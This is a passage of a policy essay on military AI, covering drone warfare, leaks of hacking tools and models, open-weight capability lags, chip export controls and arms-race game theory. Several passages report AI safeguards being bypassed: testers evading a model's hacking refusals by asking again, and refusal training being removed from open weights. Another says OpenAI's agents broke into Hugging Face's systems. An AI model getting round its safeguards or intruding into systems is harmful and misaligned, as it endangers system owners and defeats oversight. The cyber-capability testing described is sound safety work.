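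The war badly damaged Iran's military, but its political results were much less clear. Gabbard reported in March that Iran had lost most of its ability to project conventional power, but that its government appeared intact. In August, Steckler concluded that AI had made American strikes faster and more numerous without bringing strategic success or changing how the United States fights. Because the United States and Israel had much stronger air forces than Iran, we can't tell from the war how much of the damage was due to AI.

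The two sides in Ukraine are more evenly matched, and advantages there have been short-lived. Both use huge numbers of drones, and the U.S. Intelligence Community observes that each develops new measures and countermeasures within weeks. Scharre expects advantages to be short-lived more widely, and thinks drones and AI will not give the United States the long lead over its opponents that stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons did.

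If Scharre is right, the official language of "dominance" is misplaced, but a more modest case for building military AI survives. An army can lose badly because it lacks a technology that gives no lasting advantage to those who have it, as an army without radios would. The harm of having no military AI, which is h_r, may therefore be large even if the benefit of being ahead is small.

The systems that matter most in Ukraine are also less autonomous than the debate often suggests. Steckler writes that every uncrewed system there still needs at least one human pilot, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. AI mostly helps these pilots navigate, recognise targets and keep a drone on course after the radio link fails. A state that gave up autonomous weapons but kept these aids would lose relatively little of what AI currently offers on the battlefield. That could change quickly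 if fully autonomous drones became reliable, because they would need neither a radio link nor a trained pilot for each aircraft.

### Years to absorb a new model

Much of the American debate concerns how far the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. Most estimates put the lead at some months. The Cipher Brief calls such a lead "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint", because armed forces need years to turn new AI into an advantage in battle.

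Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, has plenty of evidence that the Pentagon moves slowly. In 2023 it started the Replicator programme to deliver several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025 the programme had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblade drones, which cost about $100,000 each, compared with less than $1,000 for most of the expendable drones used in Ukraine. Two officials involved blamed the procurement process. The programme had no budget of its own, so it had to use the armed services' existing contracts, and a committee of the services chose the aircraft.

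Militaries also do not always use the systems they receive. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of an American warship postponed an AI software update because he was unsure about relying on it in combat. The Army spent about a decade pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones that could not keep up with them. A squadron in which Steckler served won an award partly for persisting with the scheme, but some units eventually left the drones at home when they deployed.

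Slow adoption weakens the case for hurrying, but it also applies to rivals. The United States has longer to respond than a comparison of models suggests if the Chinese armed forces need years to absorb a new model, but a small American lead in models offers little protection if they are quicker. Aaron Estes, a former intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster and connects them better to data and command systems. Steckler thinks China has invested in the things that help technology spread through an organisation.

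The same evidence counts against waiting to build until a rival does. Washington agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, but the first did not arrive until August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months to fly them consistently. The F-16 was a mature aircraft with established training. A state that began building autonomous drones at the start of a war would also have to find parts, write doctrine and train crews. Steckler warns that by then it might be too late, and he wants the United States to begin now.

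A state can start training specialists, collecting data, building test ranges and securing supplies of batteries and chips now, while postponing a decision on autonomous weapons. These preparations would shorten the time it was vulnerable if it later had to catch up, and they carry little of the accident risk of fielding the weapons. But a rival may well read them as a sign that the weapons are coming.

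Steckler also disagrees with Hegseth about testing. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 per cent and its budget by 80 per cent. Steckler accepts light testing for cheap drones, which Ukrainian soldiers stop using if they fail. But he argues that when more complex systems are issued before they are ready, troops either leave them unused or use them at greater risk to themselves. Skipping the tests therefore either gains the state no speed or increases the risk from its own programme.

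Cyber operations are probably an exception to much of this, because an agency can start using a new model without building a factory or rewriting doctrine. If Mythos finds a weakness in a military network six months before a Chinese model can, the network's owners have six months to fix it. Bessent's claim is therefore more plausible for hacking than for drones, although the lead helps only if the owners make the repairs in time.

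### Matching a rival or defending against it

The fourth premise is that a state's own systems reduce the harm its rivals can do. This is often true, but copying a rival's weapon may not be the best response to it. A state can defend against attack drones with jammers, decoys and interceptors, some of them very cheap, rather than with attack drones of its own. Russian and Ukrainian forces use inflatable and plywood copies of weapons to mislead surveillance. US Marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. China is reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms.

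Cheap defences can become ineffective as quickly as new weapons do. Jamming worked well against radio-controlled drones until armies began to steer some drones through fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot affect. A drone that navigates by itself is also immune. A state that relies on defence has to keep changing its defences, and needs engineers who understand the attacking systems well enough to anticipate the next change.

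Some of the best defences are military AI. Steckler mentions a missile heading for a city as a case where full autonomy could save lives. A state that chooses defence may therefore still accept some risk from its own military AI. That risk is probably lower than with a weapon that searches for people or vehicles, because a defensive system usually engages incoming missiles and drones. However, the Patriot shootdowns show that defensive systems can still be fatal.

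Defence is also less useful for deterrence. A rival that expects its drones to face at most jammers may decide that it risks little by attacking. But a country with ordinary missiles and aircraft can already punish a drone attack, so AI of its own adds to deterrence only if it makes that punishment more likely or more severe.

The balance differs for each kind of harm. In cyberspace, matching and defending overlap, because the same model can find weaknesses to repair or to exploit. NSA officials argue that without Mythos, it would be much harder to find and fix weaknesses in American military systems. That is a good argument for using Mythos on American networks. It is a weaker argument for searching for weaknesses in Chinese networks, because doing so protects the United States only indirectly, by deterring an attack or giving warning of one.

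Copying a rival's system does very little to protect a state's own nuclear forces, because being able to track enemy submarines does not make its own harder to find. The political scientist James Fearon has argued that countermeasures may protect nuclear deterrents, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose a state has 40 hidden launchers, and its rival has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, two launchers survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13 per cent, so the attacker faces an 87 per cent chance of some retaliation. If decoys and more frequent movement lower the rival's success rate to 80 per cent, an average of eight launchers survive, and the chance of destroying them all falls to about one in 7,500.

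The weak point in this calculation is the assumption of independence, because a single breakthrough, such as software that recognises every launcher of a certain type, could expose the whole force at once. The state might not know about the breakthrough. Countermeasures therefore work best when varied, so that one discovery does not defeat them all.

Matching an adversary's military AI helps least against terrorists and criminals. A state has little to threaten in return when a group holds no territory, and more capable American weapons would not prevent the biological attack that Amodei fears. Protection depends more on interceptors, repaired software, public health and keeping dangerous models out of such groups' hands. Bessent said in May that Washington and Beijing would draw up a protocol for the last of these.

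### When going without is less harmful

The original example set h_r at 20, which made the expected loss from restraint 10, compared with 8.6 from building. If defences of the kinds described above reduce h_r to 12, the expected loss from restraint falls to 0.5 × 12 = 6, while the loss from building stays at 8.6. Restraint is then better, provided the defences cost less than the difference of 2.6. h_r could also be lower if the rival had the system but took years to use it well.

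Some of these defences would also help a state that builds. If they reduced h_b from 8 to 5, the total for building would be 3 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5, only half a unit worse than restraint. A small increase in q_r, from 0.5 to 0.55, would then make building the better choice again.

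## How one state's military AI reaches its adversaries

Some of the military AI that a rival fields may come from the state defending against it, because spies steal the state's software, laboratories publish their models and enemy troops recover its weapons from the battlefield. The state's own programme then becomes a source of adversary risk. The sum has so far assumed that the rival builds its system itself. Dropping that assumption mainly raises h_b, the harm to the state when both sides have the system.

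### EternalBlue

The clearest precedent is EternalBlue, a hacking tool that did not involve AI. The US National Security Agency wrote it to exploit a flaw in the file-sharing software of Microsoft Windows. An attacker who sent specially formed messages to an unprotected computer could run any program on it without a password or a click from the user. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used the tool for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw.

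Microsoft patched the flaw that EternalBlue exploited on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online, and on 12 May hackers used it in WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military intelligence used EternalBlue in NotPetya, which it planted in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine and caused about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate, with heavy losses at the American drug maker Merck.

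A worldwide attack came four weeks after the leak, and two adversaries of the United States used EternalBlue within three months. The tool was not the only cause of the damage. A patch had been available for two months when WannaCry struck, but many computer owners had not installed it. NotPetya also stole passwords, which let it spread to patched computers.

A rival may be able to copy a tool by observing its use, without needing a leak. The security firm Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group linked to China had used a version of NSA tools since March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt the tools from network traffic it recorded during an American attack.

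### What a thief still lacks

AI developers have had thefts and leaks too. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for the benefit of China. The files he stole described the chips and software Google uses to train its models, not the models themselves. In 2023 Meta gave the parameters of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone posted them on a public forum.

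An AI model is small enough to carry away on a portable drive. Moonshot, a Chinese company, says its newest model has about three trillion parameters, which would take up about three terabytes at one byte each. Running the model takes more hardware than running EternalBlue, which worked on an ordinary computer. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy of the model would need about 38 H100s. A government could easily get that many, but a militia would probably have to rent them.

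A thief who copies a military AI model does not get everything needed to use it. A targeting model trained on one country's satellites and drones may do badly with another country's sensors, because their data differs from its training data. The thief also needs a supply of fresh data, links to weapons, and troops who have practised with the system. The Pentagon's difficulties with adopting AI suggest that putting these in place takes years.

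Hacking models need much less of this, and once running they need little beyond a network connection and a target. A hacking model may also stay useful for longer than EternalBlue, because it can look for new flaws, while EternalBlue stopped working on each computer once the owner installed the repair. Repairs may even help a model attack computers that don't have them yet. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, lists an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. EternalBlue is therefore a good guide to what could follow the theft of a hacking model, but not the theft of targeting software.

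### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it, so adversaries don't have to steal it. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at three Chinese institutions, two of them under the armed forces' Academy of Military Science, had built a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT by adapting an early version of Meta's Llama with about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce the ban. Days after the report, Meta gave American defence agencies and contractors permission to use Llama.

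ChatBIT shows that the Chinese armed forces had access to American models, but it is weak evidence that they gained much. The model was small and already outdated, and Reuters could not establish whether anyone had put the tool into service. Chinese alternatives have since improved. In October 2025 Reuters reported about a dozen tenders from that year in which Chinese military bodies mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. It also described a military vehicle that the state arms maker Norinco said ran on DeepSeek. Chinese units would lose little if American companies stopped publishing their models now.

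The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so China also has to worry about who uses them. The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that in October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on AI hacking tools, citing the danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing it. The model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own hacking test, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained with that data. Nobody outside the company has verified those figures. Even the weakened model beat its predecessor.

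Developers of closed models can monitor users, block accounts and withdraw a model that proves dangerous. They lose those options once they publish the parameters, and anyone can then train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Even that training may be unnecessary. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but that testers got round the refusals simply by asking again.

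Publishing a model also helps defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive thinks the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in the article thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

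### Training on a rival's outputs

A laboratory can also learn from a closed model without seeing its parameters. In a process called distillation, it sends the model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch, although the copy may be weaker on problems that the questions did not cover.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and improve their own models. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, so its account is not neutral. The account also cannot show how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models.

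Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, is a disputed example. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, calls the model "somewhat distilled" and thinks it probably does better on benchmarks than in practice. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be why the model lags in hacking. That would make sense if American companies' safeguards had kept answers about hacking out of the material Moonshot collected, but the evidence is thin.

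### How far behind the copies are

The lag between closed and open models is a rough guide to how long a rival must wait to get a similar capability for free. Researchers usually estimate it by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their release dates.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of general capability. It found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The gap was 8 index points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On a separate index for hacking, it put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October.

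AISI tested the hacking ability of open models in two ways. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The network had no active defenders, but AISI thinks its set-up led it to slightly underestimate what the open models can do.

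The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, compares Chinese models with American ones. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It used a statistical method from school examinations, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

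DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's ability scale, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so if DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI estimated that the Chinese model was about eight months behind, but the lag was only about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report.

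| Estimate | Comparison | Tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models | General index | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models | Hacking index | 6–7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Open and closed models | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Chinese and American models | Five subjects, including hacking | About 8 months |

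The choice of test explains much of the disagreement over how far open models lag. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and found that the public ones understated the lag by almost a factor of two. The private benchmarks may overstate it, because testers often run Chinese models through outside companies that may host them poorly.

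The Chinese model Kimi K3 shows how much a single benchmark can mislead. It beat the leading American models in a ranking of website coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) presented its release as the end of the American advantage. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute put the remaining gap at "a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce. A week after the release, British and American government testers found it "significantly below" the newest models in hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

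It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's estimate has fallen since it measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four. Mowshowitz writes that "the months are denser now", meaning that a lag of the same length becomes a larger difference in ability when the best models improve faster.

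A six-month lead can matter a great deal in hacking. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated network that AISI built with strong defences and no deliberate way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, at a typical cost of $429 and $168 respectively. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the network's router gave the models a better start than AISI intended. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so if open models stay six or seven months behind, one will match it by about April 2027. AISI cautions that the lag it measured does not predict whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps.

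None of these tests measures military performance, such as whether a drone will find its target.

### Exports, captured weapons and imitation

Weapons and their parts spread by older routes, such as export and capture. A state that exports a weapon depends on the buyer to protect it, and an enemy might recover any unit in the field. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) traces the spread of Iran's Shahed attack drones. Iran supplied the drones and their design to Russia, which now builds them in a factory in Tatarstan. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers there, who would presumably bring home some knowledge of how to make the drones.

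The United States captured an Iranian Shahed drone, took it apart and produced its own version, called LUCAS, which American forces used against Iran in the 2026 war. Iran had likewise captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011 and later displayed copies of it. Israel said that a drone it shot down in 2018 was based on the RQ-170.

These cases mostly concern airframes, engines and ordinary guidance. An AI weapon may reveal more, because a drone that recognises targets by itself must carry its recognition model on board. An enemy who extracts the model can test thousands of decoys and paint patterns against it, then use those that fool it against every other drone with the same software. Designers can encrypt the model or have the drone erase it after a crash, but neither is certain to work every time.

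Ordinary trade can also supply an adversary. Russia's Lancet drones recognise targets in the last part of their flight using Jetson modules, small computers that the American company Nvidia sells for robots and other devices. Kempkey and colleagues also cite an estimate that China supplies 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones.

An army can also learn by watching what works for others. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone video and marks about 12,000 possible Russian targets a week, and Ukrainian units have used software that lets a group of drones coordinate an attack after one operator has chosen the target. A rival that reads about this learns that the approach is worth funding and can skip some of the experiments that failed. Kempkey and colleagues report that armed forces elsewhere spent more on autonomous systems and drone defences as drones proved decisive in Ukraine.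 They admit that much of this spending may have little to do with any particular demonstration. Some of it may also be a response to a rival's build-up rather than imitation.

Imitation is the hardest route to block. A state can guard its files and keep its best drones away from the front, but it cannot hide the existence of a weapon it uses in a long war. To deter rivals with the weapon, the state even has to let them know it exists.

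### Regional wars and armed groups

In wars between smaller powers, armed groups learn practical skills that they cannot download, such as flying a drone through jamming or changing tactics once the enemy has adapted. Kempkey and colleagues call these skills tacit knowledge. Fighters carry them from one war to the next. States also give weapons directly to groups that fight on their behalf. Iran used lessons from Shahed drones in Ukraine in systems that it later gave to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon.

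Mexican drug cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. In 2025, reports emerged that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones. Attacks had risen well before those reports, so the training cannot explain the rise. In Syria, Ukraine reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to the rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham in 2024. The group had made its own drones since 2019, and according to the same reporting, Ukraine's help played only a modest part.

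Kempkey and colleagues have found human skills and conventional drones moving along these routes, but no advanced AI so far. They expect the transfers to make attacks more likely to succeed, but think groups are unlikely to attempt more of them, because training does not change what a group wants. They call more severe attacks a "realistic possibility" once AI starts to spread in the same way. They are most concerned about software that coordinates swarms, which in the worst case could spread chemical or biological agents. Many groups would still lack the materials and organisation for such an attack, and groups that depend on local people for recruits and money have reasons not to kill them indiscriminately.

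The evidence is limited, but it matters for the comparison of risks because a state that sends experimental drones to a friendly army to counter one adversary, such as Russia, may end up strengthening another, such as a cartel on its own border. The sum used to compare the risks includes only one rival, so it omits this possibility.

### How chip export controls work

The United States cannot recall a published model or make other armies forget what they saw in Ukraine. It has more influence over chips, because American companies design most of the best ones. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment that China could use to modernise its armed forces. A year later, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes, it extended the restrictions to less powerful chips and to more countries through which buyers could reroute them. (Some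 arms-control proposals would also use chips to check whether states keep to agreed limits.)

Controls on advanced chips are meant to slow a rival's training of new models. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips running for months. A laboratory with fewer or slower chips must train for longer or settle for a smaller model. If the controls work, a rival's best model arrives later and fewer people can use it at once.

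Chinese companies got around the controls on chip shipments by renting chips that stayed in other countries. Smugglers also brought chips into China. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against such renting, which took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the limit applies across linked sites and covers customers acting for a Chinese company. Data centres with existing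 Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report each month.

*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports TechCrunch's calculation that the limit equals the maximum power of about 750 H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a laboratory might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 750 chips would need a little over seven months to train such a model. Training GPT-5, for which Epoch AI gives a speculative figure of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would take about seven years.

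The same 750 chips could hold almost 20 copies of a three-trillion-parameter model that someone else had already trained. The rule therefore restricts training much more than use. It does not cover the small Jetson computers in Russian drones, which are far less powerful than the chips it restricts.

The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration had never enforced. The repeal removed a licence requirement for exporting the parameters of advanced closed models (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The practical loss is probably small, since thieves would have ignored the requirement and it did not cover models that developers had published.

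### Delay or self-sufficiency

Supporters think the controls buy time. When the Biden administration announced the Diffusion Rule, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said it would help keep the most advanced AI out of the hands of adversaries. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, lent her claim some support in 2024 when he said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money. According to the news report *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the November rule will probably hurt Chinese companies that train models in Malaysia and Thailand.

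Nvidia argues that the controls help China in the long run. It called the Diffusion Rule "misguided" and warned that the rule risked "squandering America's hard-won technological advantage", as quoted in Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that the controls had given Chinese chip makers the determination and government support to develop faster. Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, so it would oppose them in any case, but the effect Huang describes is plausible. A Chinese laboratory that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to use an inferior domestic chip, and the domestic maker has less money to improve its chip without customers.

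According to DW, China has gone from as much as five years behind in the best AI to a few months behind, and its companies responded to the chip restrictions by building open models on "good enough" technology. So the restrictions have not kept China far behind. But these estimates do not settle the dispute over the restrictions, because nobody knows how close China would be without them, and smuggling, rented chips and distillation all weakened their effect.

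Both sides may be right about different periods. The controls could set China back a year or two now but leave it with a chip industry in the 2030s that Washington cannot influence. An American planner who thinks a war over Taiwan is most likely in the next few years might accept that tradeoff, but one who expects a rivalry lasting several decades should be more reluctant.

The controls are also an imprecise way to restrain armed forces, because they mostly affect commercial companies, which use far more chips than any army. A military unit running a published model needs comparatively few chips and could use Chinese ones, even if they are slower. The controls are therefore most useful against military abilities that appear first in the largest new models, such as hacking, and least useful against cheap drones.

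### Leaks in the sum

A state should count against its own programme only the leaks that restraint would have prevented. If Chinese officers download a commercial model that an American company would have published anyway, the harm occurs whether or not the Pentagon builds anything, so it counts in both h_r and h_b. EternalBlue was different because the NSA had built the weapon that others used against American companies.

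Suppose a leak from the state's own military systems would make the rival's version more dangerous and raise h_b from 8 to 11. If there is an even chance of a leak, the expected value of h_b is 9.5 and the expected harm from building is 3 + 0.7 × 9.5 = 9.65, slightly less than the 10 from restraint. The two choices are equal when the chance of a leak is two in three. If a leak is certain, the expected harm from building is 3 + 0.7 × 11 = 10.7, and restraint is the better choice.

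## Arms races and the security dilemma

In the hypothetical calculation, the rival has a 70 per cent chance of fielding its system if the state builds its own and a 50 per cent chance if the state holds back. How realistic that difference is depends on why the rival builds. A government that arms out of fear will build more if its neighbour arms, and may build less if its neighbour stops. A government that wants territory or dominance will arm anyway, and its neighbour's restraint only makes its plans easier to carry out.

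### Fear or ambition

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how governments that only want to keep what they have can still end up arming against each other. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each protects itself, and much of what makes one state safer makes others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also cut Germany off from its colonies and trade. When Germany built a fleet, British ministers saw it as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis thought they were partly right but had overlooked how exposed Germany already was.

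Governments make the security dilemma worse when they assume that everyone knows their intentions are peaceful, because they then take any objection as a sign of hostility. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed only at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt threatened should remember the biblical line that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. Charles Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), summarises the result as Jervis's "spiral model", in which states that seek only security drive each other into competition.

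The opposite mistake, treating an ambitious rival as a frightened one, can be worse. Partly because of their views about how the First World War had started, many British leaders of the 1930s believed that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis writes that their policy would have suited a Germany content with its borders but instead helped to destroy Europe. A government can therefore understand the security dilemma and still not know whether its rival is afraid or ambitious.

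Outsiders have little evidence of whether a military AI system is meant for defense or attack. A drone that flies beside a fighter jet can defend its own country's airspace or attack another country's, and the difference may lie in software, which satellites cannot photograph.

### Two games

Jervis took one of his models from Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch the stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he may eat, but the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but each will chase a rabbit if he suspects that someone else is about to.

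Two states that must decide at the same time whether to build an AI weapon could be in a similar position. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for one of the states.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| State builds | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will show restraint. The expected values are:

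restraint = 4p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p

building = 3p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraint is better than building only if p, the probability that the rival shows restraint, is above 2/3, since only then is 4p more than 2 + p. A government that sees a 60 per cent chance of the rival's restraint should build, because building is worth 2.6 and restraint 2.4. If the rival reasons the same way, both build and get 2 each, although both would have preferred mutual restraint, which is worth 4 to each.

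Now suppose that building alone is worth 5, perhaps because the state could use its advantage to force concessions. The expected value of building becomes 5p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for every p. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance alone cannot solve it because building is now better even if the state is certain that its rival will hold back.

The dispute over military AI is partly about which of these games states are in. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that supporters of an AI race in effect assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. They reject that assumption, partly because racing makes the rival more likely to race. Someone who expects AI to bring lasting dominance will value building alone at 5 or more. If advantages in drones and AI are as short-lived as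 Scharre expects, the value may be closer to 3.

The two governments may also value the outcomes differently. Washington might prefer mutual restraint, but it still has to build military AI if Beijing would rather be the only one to have it. Beijing also has to judge what Washington prefers, and American officials' promises of "global AI dominance" give Chinese planners some reason to think that the United States would not settle for mutual restraint.

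Jervis thought that the fear of being the only one to hold back was the strongest cause of the security dilemma. If defences raise the value of restraining alone from 0 to 1 in the first game, the state needs only a 50 per cent chance that its rival will hold back, rather than 67 per cent, to justify holding back itself. A state that can survive an unpleasant surprise can wait to see what its rival does. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued that the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a temporary Soviet lead. Supporters thought that such a lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. Governments can also raise the chance of restraint itself, for instance by allowing inspections.

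Repetition also makes restraint easier to sustain, even in a prisoner's dilemma. If a state breaks a period of mutual restraint and its rival responds by building in every later round, the state gains 1 in the first round (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in each round after that (2 instead of 4). Cheating is then worthwhile only if the state values each round less than a third as much as the one before. Repetition has this effect only if the rival can notice the cheating and there are later rounds, so it fails if one side can win permanently.

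The worst outcome could also be that both sides build, for example if two automated forces were likely to start a nuclear war. Jervis calls this game Chicken. Each side would rather back down than have both build, so each tries to convince the other that it will never back down.

A comparison of risks can go wrong before anyone estimates them, by leaving out a possible outcome. In 1903 a British officer considered what would happen if only Britain built a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, if only Russia did, and if both did. He concluded that Britain should build one. Jervis points out that the officer never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build a railway.

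### Trading safety for speed

A race can affect how carefully states build military AI, as well as whether they build it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

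Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the winner. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the trailing team accepts defeat, its expected value is s × (1 − e), where s is the leader's safety. To win, it must make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning is then worth about s − Δ to it. It has no reason to overtake as long as:

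s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), or s ≤ Δ / e

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the other team to overtake it, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This formula matches the published result.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The trailing team's payoff would be 0.2 whether it accepted defeat (0.4 × 0.5) or overtook (0.4 − 0.2), so it stays behind. Either halving enmity to 0.25 or doubling the lead to 0.4 would raise safety to 0.8 and cut the chance of disaster to 20 per cent.

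Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. They averaged the risk over capabilities drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, ability matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Situation | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
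| Ability matters a lot, maximum enmity (µ = 2, e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Ability matters little, moderate enmity (µ = 0.5, e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both cases. Teams that know they are nearly level have a strong reason to cut safety a little, because a small cut could decide the race. But full openness is not always worse than partial secrecy, as the second row shows.

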